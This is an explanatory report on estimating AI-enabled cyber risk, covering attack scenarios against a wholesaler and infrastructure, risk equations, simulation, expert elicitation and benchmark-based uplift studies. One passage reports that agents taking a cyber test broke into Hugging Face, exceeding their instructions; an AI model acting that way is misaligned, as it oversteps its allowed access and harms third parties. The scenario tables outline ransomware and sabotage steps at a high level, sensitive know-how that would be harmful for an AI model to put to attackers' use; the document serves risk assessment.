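| 1 | OC1 | Organisation with money or data | Deceive staff by message, for example by posing as a supplier to divert a payment |
| 2 | OC2 | Organisation with money or data | Buy stolen login details, copy data and demand payment |
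| 3 | OC2 | Organisation with money or data | Use phishing and password-stealing software to gain access, as brokers who sell such access do |
| 4 | OC3 | Organisation with money or data | Overwhelm its online services with traffic from many computers |
| 5 | OC3 | Small enterprise with money or data | Enter through a public-facing application, then encrypt files and threaten to publish stolen data |
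| 6 | OC3 | Large enterprise with money or data | The same attack as in 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Move from office computers to the systems that run machinery, then sabotage them |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same attack as in 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Target of state espionage | Copy data out with malware that keeps changing its code to avoid detection |

The wholesaler is in scenario 5. The researchers paired scenario 5 with 6, and 7 with 8, to see whether AI helps the same attackers move on to larger and better defended targets.

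The list has two limitations. Because of the rule about AI, the researchers picked attacks in which they already expected AI to help, so an average over the nine scenarios would be a poor guide to cybercrime in general. The targets are also unevenly spread. Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations with money or data, and none concerns transport or emergency services, so a regulator worried about an attack on a port or an ambulance dispatch centre would have to build another scenario. According to the methodology paper, scenarios must represent a large enough part of the possible harm if companies are to use them to decide whether to release a model.

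### When to split a tactic

Experts may find a tactic such as initial access too broad to estimate, because a group can enter a network in many ways and AI may help with some much more than others. Murray and colleagues therefore divide a tactic into techniques when testers would measure the relevant AI abilities differently for each one, and they include only techniques essential to the scenario. They leave a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds, since dividing it would hardly change the result, or if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed. For example, they don't divide initial access by a state, because states' methods vary widely and often remain secret.

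The techniques then need a rule for combining them:

- **AND**: the attacker must succeed with every technique. To make both demands, the group must copy the records and encrypt the files.
- **OR**: one success is enough, and the attacker can try every technique in the same attack. The group can attack the ordering page and, if that fails, send the staff a deceptive email.
- **CHOICE**: one success is enough, but the attacker can try only one technique per attack. This would apply if a failed attempt on the ordering page alerted the staff and ended the attack.

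The difference between OR and CHOICE is easy to overlook, but it can change the estimate considerably, because OR lets the attacker try a second route if the first fails. AI might also turn a CHOICE into an OR. If a model helps the group probe the ordering page without alerting anyone, the group can fail there and still try the email.

Breaking a scenario into more steps does not always make a model more accurate. According to the methodology paper, narrow steps are easier to estimate, make it clearer where AI makes a difference and match the narrow abilities that benchmarks test. But an expert who estimates initial access as a whole can consider every route they know of, while a list of two or three techniques leaves the other routes out. Experts who estimate separate steps may also imagine different attacks. If one pictures a quick, noisy break-in and another a patient one, their combined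 estimates would describe an attack that no group would carry out.

### Looking for what the list leaves out

The grid of actors, targets and vectors produces only attack scenarios, because every cell needs an attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system instead. Their framework, Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries and includes a workbook for assessors. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's "aspects" in four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as running commands on a network) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they consider how it could combine with others, and what harm could follow if the system were good or bad at something. They then trace paths forwards from the aspects and backwards from the possible harms.

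Suppose the wholesaler's contractor uses an AI agent to tidy up old files, and the agent mistakenly deletes the backups and the orders database. The firm closes for three weeks. A grid of threat actors would omit this scenario because no criminal is involved, but an assessor who asks what happens when a capable agent is careless has a good chance of finding it.

This breadth produces a very long list, which Murray and colleagues call systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues ask only for rough estimates of likelihood and severity, in bands that can each span a factor of ten or so. This makes a long list more manageable but gives less precise answers about any one scenario. Assessors are also unlikely to find a hazard that comes from an aspect missing from the taxonomy. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks are "unknown unknowns" and advise assessors to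 leave a generous margin for them. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but this is not an independent judgement because Wisakanto is one of their co-authors.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) relies on imagination instead of a taxonomy. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that "God alone knows". One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, which moves it from the unknown group to the imagined one. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the catastrophe's probability and the loss it would cause. The first team combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes another story.

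The precedent for the proposal comes from the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme, which sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. This supports only part of the proposal, because the Treasury didn't ask for the probability of the attack, which is much harder to estimate.

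Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating. Let λ be the estimated number of such events per year, ξ the average loss from each and π the chance that the analyst would take the event into account anyway. The error in the analyst's estimate of annual loss is:

β = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect that once in a hundred years, criminals will attack thousands of wholesalers at once through a shared supplier of ordering software, causing $200 million in losses. That is an average of $2 million a year, which an analyst with a 25% chance of considering the attack would underestimate by $1.5 million on average. But the formula measures this error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If they have exaggerated the danger, an analyst who never thought of it may be closer to the truth. The model allows for random mistakes by the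 underwriters, and a separate analysis covers exaggerated fears, but the mathematics does not show that the underwriters would be right on average.

### Attacks without precedent

One possible objection to a list built from past cases is that it leaves out unprecedented kinds of attack. Carpenter and colleagues call the underlying mistake the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that the worst event in memory is the worst that can happen. The nine scenarios are open to this objection because history influenced them through the study of past incidents, the catalogue of known tactics and the rule that favours common attacks.

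Murray and colleagues partly answer this objection by deliberately including a few novel elements. Researchers using their method also look for attacks that only AI would make possible, such as attacks on electricity grids at a speed and scale that defeat existing defences. Broad tactics also help, because if criminals invent a new way into the wholesaler's network, it still counts as initial access and only the chance of success changes.

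OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and this reply only partly covers that case. MITRE's tactics could probably describe much of what the agents did. But no criminal or state set out to attack the company, so the event doesn't fit naturally on a scale from hobbyists to top-priority state operations. Researchers could have found a scenario of this kind by starting from the AI system, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, or by writing stories about agents that exceed their instructions.

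Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that storytellers are biased too. They may stay close to events they remember, or prefer dramatic disasters to dull ones. They reply that biased speculation is still better than none if it produces new scenarios. This argument is convincing for drawing up a list but less so for estimating total risk, because a team that writes ten stories about power cuts and none about payroll systems could give a badly distorted picture. Publishing the stories could also give ideas to criminals.

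### Stories that seem too likely

Detailed stories often seem more likely than they are. "Criminals enter a wholesaler through its ordering page in December, find incomplete backups and close it for three weeks" cannot be more probable than "criminals close a wholesaler for three weeks", because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Readers may still find the longer description more believable, because each detail helps to explain the next. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

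Carpenter and colleagues keep the storytellers and the underwriters apart, partly because underwriters who did not write a story are less attached to it and may give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues also examine a case in which the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows, but they assume this and offer no evidence for it. Experience with ordinary claims may not help much in judging an event that has never happened, and underwriters can find a vivid story persuasive too.

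The underwriters also need to define the event whose probability they are estimating. If a scenario describes a bomb on one street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular morning, an insurer needs the chance of any similar attack on any similar city, because the chance of that exact attack is practically zero and of little use. Someone must therefore decide which details define the event and which only make the loss calculable. Carpenter and colleagues raise this question but do not settle it. For the wholesaler, the state of the backups should count as a defining detail because it changes the loss, but the underwriters could leave the month open unless sales are seasonal.

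Dividing a scenario into steps can help keep experts from overestimating an attacker's chance of success, because giving a separate probability for each step shows them how many things have to go right. But if the model leaves out ways that real attackers could get around a step, the calculated chance of success will be too low. Murray and colleagues guard against this by omitting steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and by not counting the same cause of failure twice.

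## How a scenario becomes an estimate of loss

Once a scenario names the attackers, the target and the steps, four numbers are enough to calculate a loss from it. Murray and colleagues use the same equation for each of their nine cyberattacks:

Expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

"Expected" means the average over many years in the same conditions. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues start from a more general version with three terms: how often the sequence of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. For deliberate attacks, they split the first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could change each for different reasons. A tool that makes ransomware more profitable may attract new groups, while a tool that saves time lets existing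 groups attack more firms.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts on firms like the wholesaler. They get into the network in 200 cases. In 100 of those they gain administrator rights, in 50 of those they reach the backups, and in 40 of those they encrypt the files. The success rate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%, which is also the product of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of completing a step given that the attackers have completed the steps before it. In symbols, with s₁ to s₄ for success at each step and a vertical bar for "given":

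P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃)

This works because every step is necessary.

An estimate can be wrong if it ignores how the chance of completing one step depends on the steps before it. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful, and attackers complete each of two steps 80% of the time against careless firms and 20% of the time against careful ones. Each step succeeds half the time on average, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance is 34%, because most of the firms that let attackers past the first step are careless. Once attackers are past the first step, the second succeeds 68% of the time.

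Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the probability of each step given only that the previous step succeeded. If an attack ends at its first failure, this gives the same answer as conditioning on all the earlier steps, because a group that has completed the third step must also have completed the first two. But for later steps, the experts have to picture only firms whose defences have already failed several times. An expert who pictures an average firm will probably set the later probabilities too low.

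### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one year of ransomware attacks on small firms, first without significant help from AI and then with it.

| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
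| Chance of reaching the backups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Probability of success (all four steps) | 0.04 | 0.072 | 1.8 |
| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 648 | 3.24 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected annual loss | $40 million | $162 million | 4.05 |

The loss quadruples because the inputs are multiplied together, although none rises by more than half. Defenders can use the same multiplication to reduce the loss, even at a step where AI made no difference. If firms halved the chance that attackers reach their backups, for example, the loss with AI would fall from $162 million to $81 million.

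Murray and colleagues estimate a baseline loss of $102 million a year for the real version of this attack. The victims are firms with 75 to 250 employees, somewhat larger than the wholesaler. They multiply 10 criminal groups by 200 attempts each, a success rate of 6.4% and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack.

The figure of 10 groups comes from multiplying a starting count by a series of shares. The researchers start with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by another gang. They assume that about a third are groups of the right size and skill, that 40% of these target firms of this size, and that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data. Finally, they count only the 29% that get in by exploiting a software flaw. Two of these shares are plain assumptions, and the researchers put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups.

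They also check whether the estimate implies a realistic income for the criminals. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they find plausible. This check could catch a tenfold error, but probably not a twofold one.

### Dividing up the increase

In the invented example, attempts rise from 5,000 in the baseline to 9,000 with AI, so volume uplift, the ratio of the two, is 1.8. Efficacy uplift, the ratio of the success rates, is also 1.8. Damage per success rises by a factor of 1.25, and the three ratios multiply to 4.05.

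The amount of the extra $122 million that comes from volume depends on the order in which the factors change. If volume rises first, it increases the loss by $32 million, from $40 million to $72 million. If volume rises last, it increases the loss by $72 million, from $90 million to $162 million. The change in volume is the same in both cases, but in the second, the other factors have already raised the average loss per attempt.

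Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 4.05 = ln 1.8 + ln 1.8 + ln 1.25
1.399 = 0.588 + 0.588 + 0.223

Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the rise, which is 42% for volume, 42% for the success rate and 16% for damage. Volume's share consists of 13% from the extra actors and 29% from the extra attempts.

This is a special case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives their average contribution across every order in which the players could join. Using the dollar figures, the method attributes about $51 million each to volume and the success rate and about $20 million to damage, nearly the same shares as before. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the loss, where each factor's contribution is the same in every order, so no averaging is needed.

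The shares can mislead anyone choosing a countermeasure. Volume's share is 42%, but cancelling the whole rise in volume would reduce the loss from $162 million to $90 million, removing 59% of the increase. The shares also don't show the size of the increase, so a scenario in which losses grow by 2% can have the same shares as one in which they quadruple.

Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no factor that consistently accounted for most of the change, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Some factors had negative shares, which would suggest that AI made attackers worse at part of the job. Most of these estimates came from language models simulating experts, and their rationales sometimes said that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the negative shares also arose partly because the models often gave narrower and more symmetrical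 ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change.

### From best guesses to ranges

The width of a range can change the average because most of the inputs are lopsided. An expert whose best guess is 10 criminal groups may think 40 possible, but the number cannot be less than zero. To use such beliefs in a calculation, analysts fit a distribution to them, which is a curve that shows how plausible each value is.

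For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its peak, the most likely value, is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), and its mean is α/(α + β). Suppose two experts both give 20% as the most likely probability that attackers get into a network, but one is more confident than the other. The confident expert's estimate might have α = 21 and β = 81, which gives a mean of 20.6%, while the unsure expert's might have α = 3 and β = 9, which gives a mean of 25%. The unsure expert's estimate therefore implies about a fifth more successful attacks.

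Quantities such as the number of attempts have no natural upper limit. For these the researchers use the PERT distribution, a version of the beta distribution stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at *m*. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The researchers treat an expert's lowest and highest plausible values as points inside the curve. The expert's stated confidence determines where those points fall, and a computer finds the *a* and *b* that fit them best.

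In a rough calculation, replacing the most likely values in the published ransomware baseline with means raises the expected loss from $102 million to about $182 million, if the success rate stays at 6.4%. The number of groups, with limits of 1 and 40 and a peak of 10, has a mean of 13.5. The published ranges for the other quantities give means of 229 attempts instead of 200 and damage of $918,000 instead of $815,000. Some of the step probabilities are skewed the other way, which would probably offset part of the increase. Murray and colleagues note that their $102 million comes from simple multiplication, not simulation. They ask experts for the most likely value because people find it easier to give than an average, but they call combining such values directly statistically unsound.

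### Networks and simulation

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies from which an analyst can calculate probabilities. In the ransomware network, the variables at the top are an AI model's scores on two cybersecurity tests. Arrows lead from the scores to the number of actors and attempts, the damage, and the chance of success at several steps, because experts have estimated how each would change with the score. Other arrows lead from the steps to the overall chance of success, and from there to the annual loss. Entering a higher score changes the estimates for all the variables below it.

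The AND and OR rules for combining techniques become formulas in the network. For AND, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, and for OR, calculates the chance that every attempt fails and subtracts it from 1. If the ordering page works 20% of the time and a deceptive email works 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. Many such networks also include a "leak", a small probability that the step succeeds by a route nobody listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that leaks are important but set them to zero for simplicity.

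The researchers considered several alternatives to a Bayesian network. Fault and event trees are easy to read but handle shared causes badly, and models that follow an attack through time need many figures that nobody has recorded. A Bayesian network can contain small trees and still let one variable, such as the attackers' skill, influence several steps at once.

With distributions in place of single numbers, multiplying the inputs by hand is no longer practical. Monte Carlo simulation replaces the calculation with repeated random sampling:

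1. The computer picks one expert at random.
2. It draws one value from each of that expert's distributions, starting at the top of the network.
3. It multiplies the values to get an annual loss.
4. It records the loss and starts again.

One draw from distributions around the invented baseline might give 80 actors, 40 attempts per actor, a success rate of 3% and damage of $150,000 per successful attack, for a loss of $14 million. Another might give 130 actors, 60 attempts, 5% and $220,000, for a loss of $86 million. After many thousands of draws, the losses form a distribution with a mean and percentiles. Murray and colleagues took 100,000 samples for one set of their ransomware estimates.

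Using only one expert's answers in each draw preserves the connections between them. Someone who believes that AI helps criminals a great deal may give high figures for everything, and mixing those answers with a sceptic's would hide how far apart the two experts' totals are. The simulation also shows how much each factor adds to the uncertainty. In the nine scenarios, all four factors added similar amounts, so most of the uncertainty would remain even with better data on any one of them.

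Touzet and colleagues warn that a simulation cannot improve poor inputs. The spread of its results is also easy to misread. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that their draws represent only the experts' uncertainty about averages, not variation from year to year. If the experts knew every input in the invented baseline exactly, every draw would give $40 million. Actual losses would still vary, because some years would have more successful attacks than others and some would have a much worse one.

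### Why the average is not enough

In the invented baseline, 200 successful attacks cost $200,000 each on average. That average could describe 200 similar attacks. It could also describe a year in which nearly every attack costs $100,000, but 1 success in 1,000 costs $100.1 million, perhaps because the victim supplies software to thousands of other firms. The mean is the same:

(0.999 × $100,000) + (0.001 × $100.1 million) = $200,000

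With 200 successes a year, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 648 successes, it is about 48%. In the baseline, the loss is about $20 million in a year without a disaster and about $120 million in a year with one. The expected annual loss is still $40 million, but the actual loss is hardly ever close to that.

Insurers often describe such losses with a compound Poisson model. It assumes that successful attacks occur independently at a steady average rate λ, so that the number in a year, N, follows the Poisson distribution. Each attack then has a cost, X, drawn independently from the same distribution. The year's loss, S, is the sum:

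S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The mean annual loss is λ × E[X], where E means the average, so the model agrees with the risk equation. The variance, which measures how much losses differ from year to year, is λ × E[X²], and squaring the costs gives the largest ones far more weight. If every attack costs exactly $200,000, the standard deviation of the baseline loss (the square root of the variance) is about $3 million. Including the rare disaster raises it to about $45 million.

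The model also gives the probability that the year's loss will exceed a given amount. This table uses the same mix of ordinary attacks and disasters for both columns and leaves out the rise in damage per successful attack.

| Annual loss larger than | 200 successes expected | 648 successes expected |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 18% | 48% |
| $200 million | 1.8% | 14% |
| $300 million | 0.1% | 2.8% |

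The expected loss is 3.24 times as high in the right column as in the left. The chance of losing more than $200 million is about 8 times as high, and the chance of losing more than $300 million is more than 20 times as high. An insurer with $200 million in reserve that looked only at the average would therefore greatly underestimate how much the risk of losses exceeding its reserve had grown.

This is a very simple heavy tail, with only two possible costs. Real losses can take any value, and the worst may be larger than anything on record. Murray and colleagues think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and they list this as a limitation of their estimates. They asked experts for a range around the average damage, not for how bad the worst attack could be. Their published range for average recovery costs, $300,000 to $1.5 million, doesn't show whether 1 attack in 1,000 costs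 $100 million. Experts are supposed to allow for such cases when they estimate the average, but few people can do that by intuition. The methodology paper concludes that the approach probably underestimates total risk when tails are heavy, and recommends modelling the tails separately.

Touzet and colleagues describe a set of levels for reporting uncertainty, which comes from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At the lower levels, an analyst names the hazard or the worst case. The next level is a single best estimate, such as $40 million, followed by a risk curve like either column of the table. The highest level is a family of curves, one for each plausible set of inputs, which shows both how much losses vary from year to year and how much the experts disagree. To produce it, an analyst would repeatedly draw from the experts' uncertain inputs and simulate many years for each draw.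 Murray and colleagues list this nested simulation among the extensions they left out of their first version.

### When the inputs move together

The risk equation multiplies averages, which gives the correct mean loss only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose half of years are quiet, with 100 successful attacks, and half are busy, with 300. Suppose also that the average damage per attack is $100,000 in half the years and $300,000 in the other half. Multiplying the overall averages, 200 attacks and $200,000 per attack, gives an expected loss of $40 million a year. The true figure is $50 million if the busy years are also the years of higher damage per attack, and $30 million if the quiet years are.

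| Relation between attacks and damage | Expected annual loss | Chance of a $90 million year |
|---|---|---|
| Busy years are always the costly ones | $50 million | 50% |
| No relation | $40 million | 25% |
| Busy years are always the cheap ones | $30 million | 0% |

The difference from $40 million is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. It could be positive for ransomware, since a flaw in widely used software might let criminals attack more firms and larger ones in the same year. It could also be negative if AI brings in many beginners who attack only very small businesses. Murray and colleagues note a related effect in their methodology paper but do not model it. More groups will probably attempt an attack if its chance of success rises. Their networks capture part of this, because a higher test score can raise both figures, but they miss any connection that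 doesn't depend on the score.

The compound Poisson model also assumes that one success does not make another more likely. But if criminals break into a shared supplier of ordering software, a hundred wholesalers may lose their files in one night. Suppose that successes come in batches of 100, with two batches in an average year, and that every success costs $200,000. The expected loss is still $40 million, but the chance of losing more than $100 million is now 1.7%. With independent attacks at the same fixed cost, that chance would be practically zero. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the first 100 failures shape the next attempt, so a model that treats every attempt as a fresh start underestimates the chance of an eventual break-in. Defenders adapt too, and a fixed set of probabilities cannot represent this.

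One remedy is to add the common cause to the network. A variable for "serious flaw in widely used software this year" could have arrows to both the number of successes and the damage. Readers can then see the assumption and dispute it, but someone has to identify the cause and estimate its effects.

Copulas can represent dependence without naming a cause. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution and leaves each unchanged. A simulation first draws two linked percentiles, such as the 90th for attacks and the 85th for damage, and then looks up the corresponding value in each distribution. The analyst can strengthen or weaken the link without asking the experts for new estimates of attacks or damage.

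Using a copula requires extra assumptions that are hard to check. The analyst must choose the strength of the link and the type of copula. Two types with the same overall correlation can give different estimates for the worst years, because one lets extreme values occur together much more often. An analyst would need a long record of extreme years to tell which is right, and no such record exists for AI-assisted attacks. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for risks in which one failure tends to accompany others, but note that a suitable one can be hard to select. Murray and colleagues decided against them to keep their cyber models simple.

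That decision is reasonable for estimating the mean. In the example above, even the strongest possible links keep the expected loss between $30 million and $50 million, while the published range for the number of ransomware groups varies by a factor of 40. The decision is much harder to defend for estimating the chance of an extreme year, which ranges from zero to 50% in the same example. An analyst who reports exceedance probabilities could at least run the simulation with no link and with a strong one, and publish both curves.

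## How test results are turned into estimates of what AI adds

When an AI model has just been released, there are no data on how criminals will use it. The most direct way to find out would be a controlled trial in which some attackers use the model and others work without it. Murray and colleagues would like more such trials, but trials are expensive, could not recruit a state's best hacking unit, and can only test existing models. The researchers therefore use test scores as risk indicators and ask experts what the scores imply.

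For the wholesaler, an expert would estimate how likely a criminal group is to get into the firm's network if it has unrestricted use of an AI model that can solve every task in this test up to a certain difficulty. The expert would do this for several levels of difficulty, then do the same for the other steps and for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage.

The answers link test scores to the numbers in the scenario. When a developer releases a new model, someone runs the test, finds the difficulty level that matches the score and looks up the estimates for that level. The same answers can be used for many models, including future ones.

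"Unrestricted" means that the estimates ignore a developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the result by the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. They left this out because determined attackers could still get around those on the best models of 2025.

### Choosing the tests

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. They wanted tests that specialists trusted, that resembled real attacks, that had fixed scoring and that no model had yet mastered. They also needed to rank the tasks by difficulty. Most of the benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

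Cybench contains about 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break a code or a program to find a hidden piece of text. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws from bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting them. The researchers used its hardest version, in which the model has to find the flaw itself.

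BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank 47 of its tasks in four ways. They combined the rankings and checked part of the result against an expert's ranking.

They then matched one benchmark to each number in the scenario. BountyBench generally covers steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems, and Cybench covers steps that need cryptography or an inventive use of tools. Neither measures skill at deceiving people or negotiating a ransom, although several of the nine scenarios depend on these skills. Some experts doubted that a model's success at puzzles was any evidence of its ability to extract a payment.

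### From a score to a level of difficulty

A model rarely solves all the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones, so its score doesn't point to a single level of difficulty. In late 2025, the best BountyBench result that the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI system that had found five flaws, or 12.5% of the total. In their ranking, these were tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, and the ranks add up to 113. The researchers then added the ranks from the easiest task upwards and stopped before the total passed 113:

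1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. This may summarize its overall ability fairly, but the experts were judging a hypothetical model with a mix of skills different from the system's.

For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. They counted the five tasks that Anthropic did not run as failures, which gave 20 out of 42, and assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest. The human experts had given estimates for only five Cybench tasks. Of these, the closest one below the model's level was a puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes. The language models later used in place of experts had considered ten tasks, and their closest match had taken the fastest team 43 minutes. The "late 2025" estimates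 from people and from language models therefore refer to slightly different abilities.

The BountyBench match for the human experts also seems to contain an error. The researchers selected a flaw in a program called LibreChat and gave its rank as 13, just below the limit of 14, but their table ranks it 16th. If the table is right, then under their rule they should have selected a much easier task, ranked third, and the human estimate for late 2025 would probably have been lower.

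### Nine experts and two hundred numbers

Murray and colleagues collected the human estimates with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what others think.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions alone and gives a first set of estimates with reasons.
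2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers in an online workshop. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion in this study.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, final set of estimates alone.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers combine the final answers.

Each estimate has four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. An expert might put the chance of getting into the wholesaler's network at 70%, with limits of 50% and 85%, and be 80% confident in that range. Experts often make the range too narrow when they have to give one for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. The protocol lets them state their own confidence, which is meant to reduce this error.

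In the ransomware scenario for small firms, each expert estimates ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, which makes 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because the work takes weeks or months, they used human experts for this scenario only.

The workshop produced arguments on both sides of almost every estimate.

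| Quantity | Why AI might increase it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could adapt old ransomware code without joining a gang | Gangs are hard to join for reasons other than skill, and one asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per group | Finding flaws and writing exploits take up most of a group's time, and AI can speed up both | Groups may avoid extra attacks that would draw attention to them |
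| Chance of moving between machines | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Chance of getting paid | AI could find more damaging files and write more persuasive demands | Payment often depends on company policy, and some victims have professional negotiators |
| Cost of recovery | Intruders who get further into a network leave more to repair | Most small firms don't divide up their networks, so intruders can already reach nearly everything |

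Most of these arguments are about how criminals and victims behave, and a score on a puzzle test gives little information about that. This helps explain why the experts disagreed most about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement on these quantities also grew as the test tasks became harder. Their disagreement about individual steps did not grow, perhaps only because those estimates are probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

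The researchers also checked whether experts with unusual views gave wider ranges. An expert who knows that eight colleagues disagree has some reason to be less certain. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the range's distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were far from the group but just as confident as everyone else. Those experts may have been right, since the group's average can be wrong.

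A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was about a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the draws in the simulation, so a single careless answer can affect the total.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. They gave the model the baseline figures and told it to divide the test task into steps, consider how the same abilities would help an attacker, and give an estimate with a range. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A second round of answers made little difference, so the researchers used only one round.

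They tested this method on the small-firm ransomware scenario, for which they had human estimates. The language model's probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 50% too low, their product is an eighth of what it should be. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

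Murray and colleagues suspect that the language model underestimates the total. But nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison shows only how closely the language model's estimates match those of nine people. The agreement on probabilities is also less impressive because the baseline already gave attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network and an 80% chance of completing the encryption. Anyone who expected AI to help had to choose a number between those figures and 100%.

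The language model also sometimes predicted less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although according to the prompt the attackers' AI could do both. The human experts, taken together, did not make this error. The five imitated experts agreed with each other more than the nine real ones did, perhaps only because one model wrote all five sets of answers.

### What the nine scenarios showed

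In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the best AI of late 2025 was higher than the baseline. The largest relative increase was for hobbyists who deceive a company's staff by message. The reasons given in the language model's explanations were personalised emails and faster research on the targets. The estimates were generally much higher still for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The researchers found no clear relation between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase.

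The ransomware estimates gave little sign that AI would help attackers take on larger targets. With AI, the number of groups attacking small firms rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. In the infrastructure estimates, the number of attackers rose faster for large facilities than for small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities rose by less.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They call the results illustrative and recommend using them cautiously for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the researchers have checked the language model against people in only one scenario. If the model underestimates some attacks more than others, the order of the risks could be wrong too.

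### Why two estimates fell

The estimated risk fell below the baseline in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. One reason is that the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. In the ransomware scenario, this lowered its estimate of the ransom.

The other reason is statistical: the language model's narrow, symmetrical ranges had lower means than the lopsided ones in the baseline. The number of groups attacking small firms can illustrate this, although it comes from a different scenario. Its baseline has a most likely value of 10 but a mean of 13.5. Suppose an estimator thinks that AI will raise the most likely value to 12, and gives limits of 8 and 16. The new mean is:

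(8 + 4 × 12 + 16) / 6 = 12

The estimator predicted more groups, but the mean fell by 11%. If the means of three of the quantities in a scenario each fell by 11%, the expected loss would fall by about 30%.

Murray and colleagues believe that both causes contributed, but they do not separate their effects. The statistical cause is probably more important. A real fall would require a state's best hackers to keep using a tool that made them worse at their job, when they could simply stop. Even the language model's explanations included the point that such hackers could limit the problem. Repeating the simulation with the baseline's lopsided ranges around the new best guesses would show how much of the fall remains.

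The same effect could have lowered the estimates in scenarios where the risk rose, because a narrow range can hide part of an increase as well as create an apparent fall.

### When a model can solve every task

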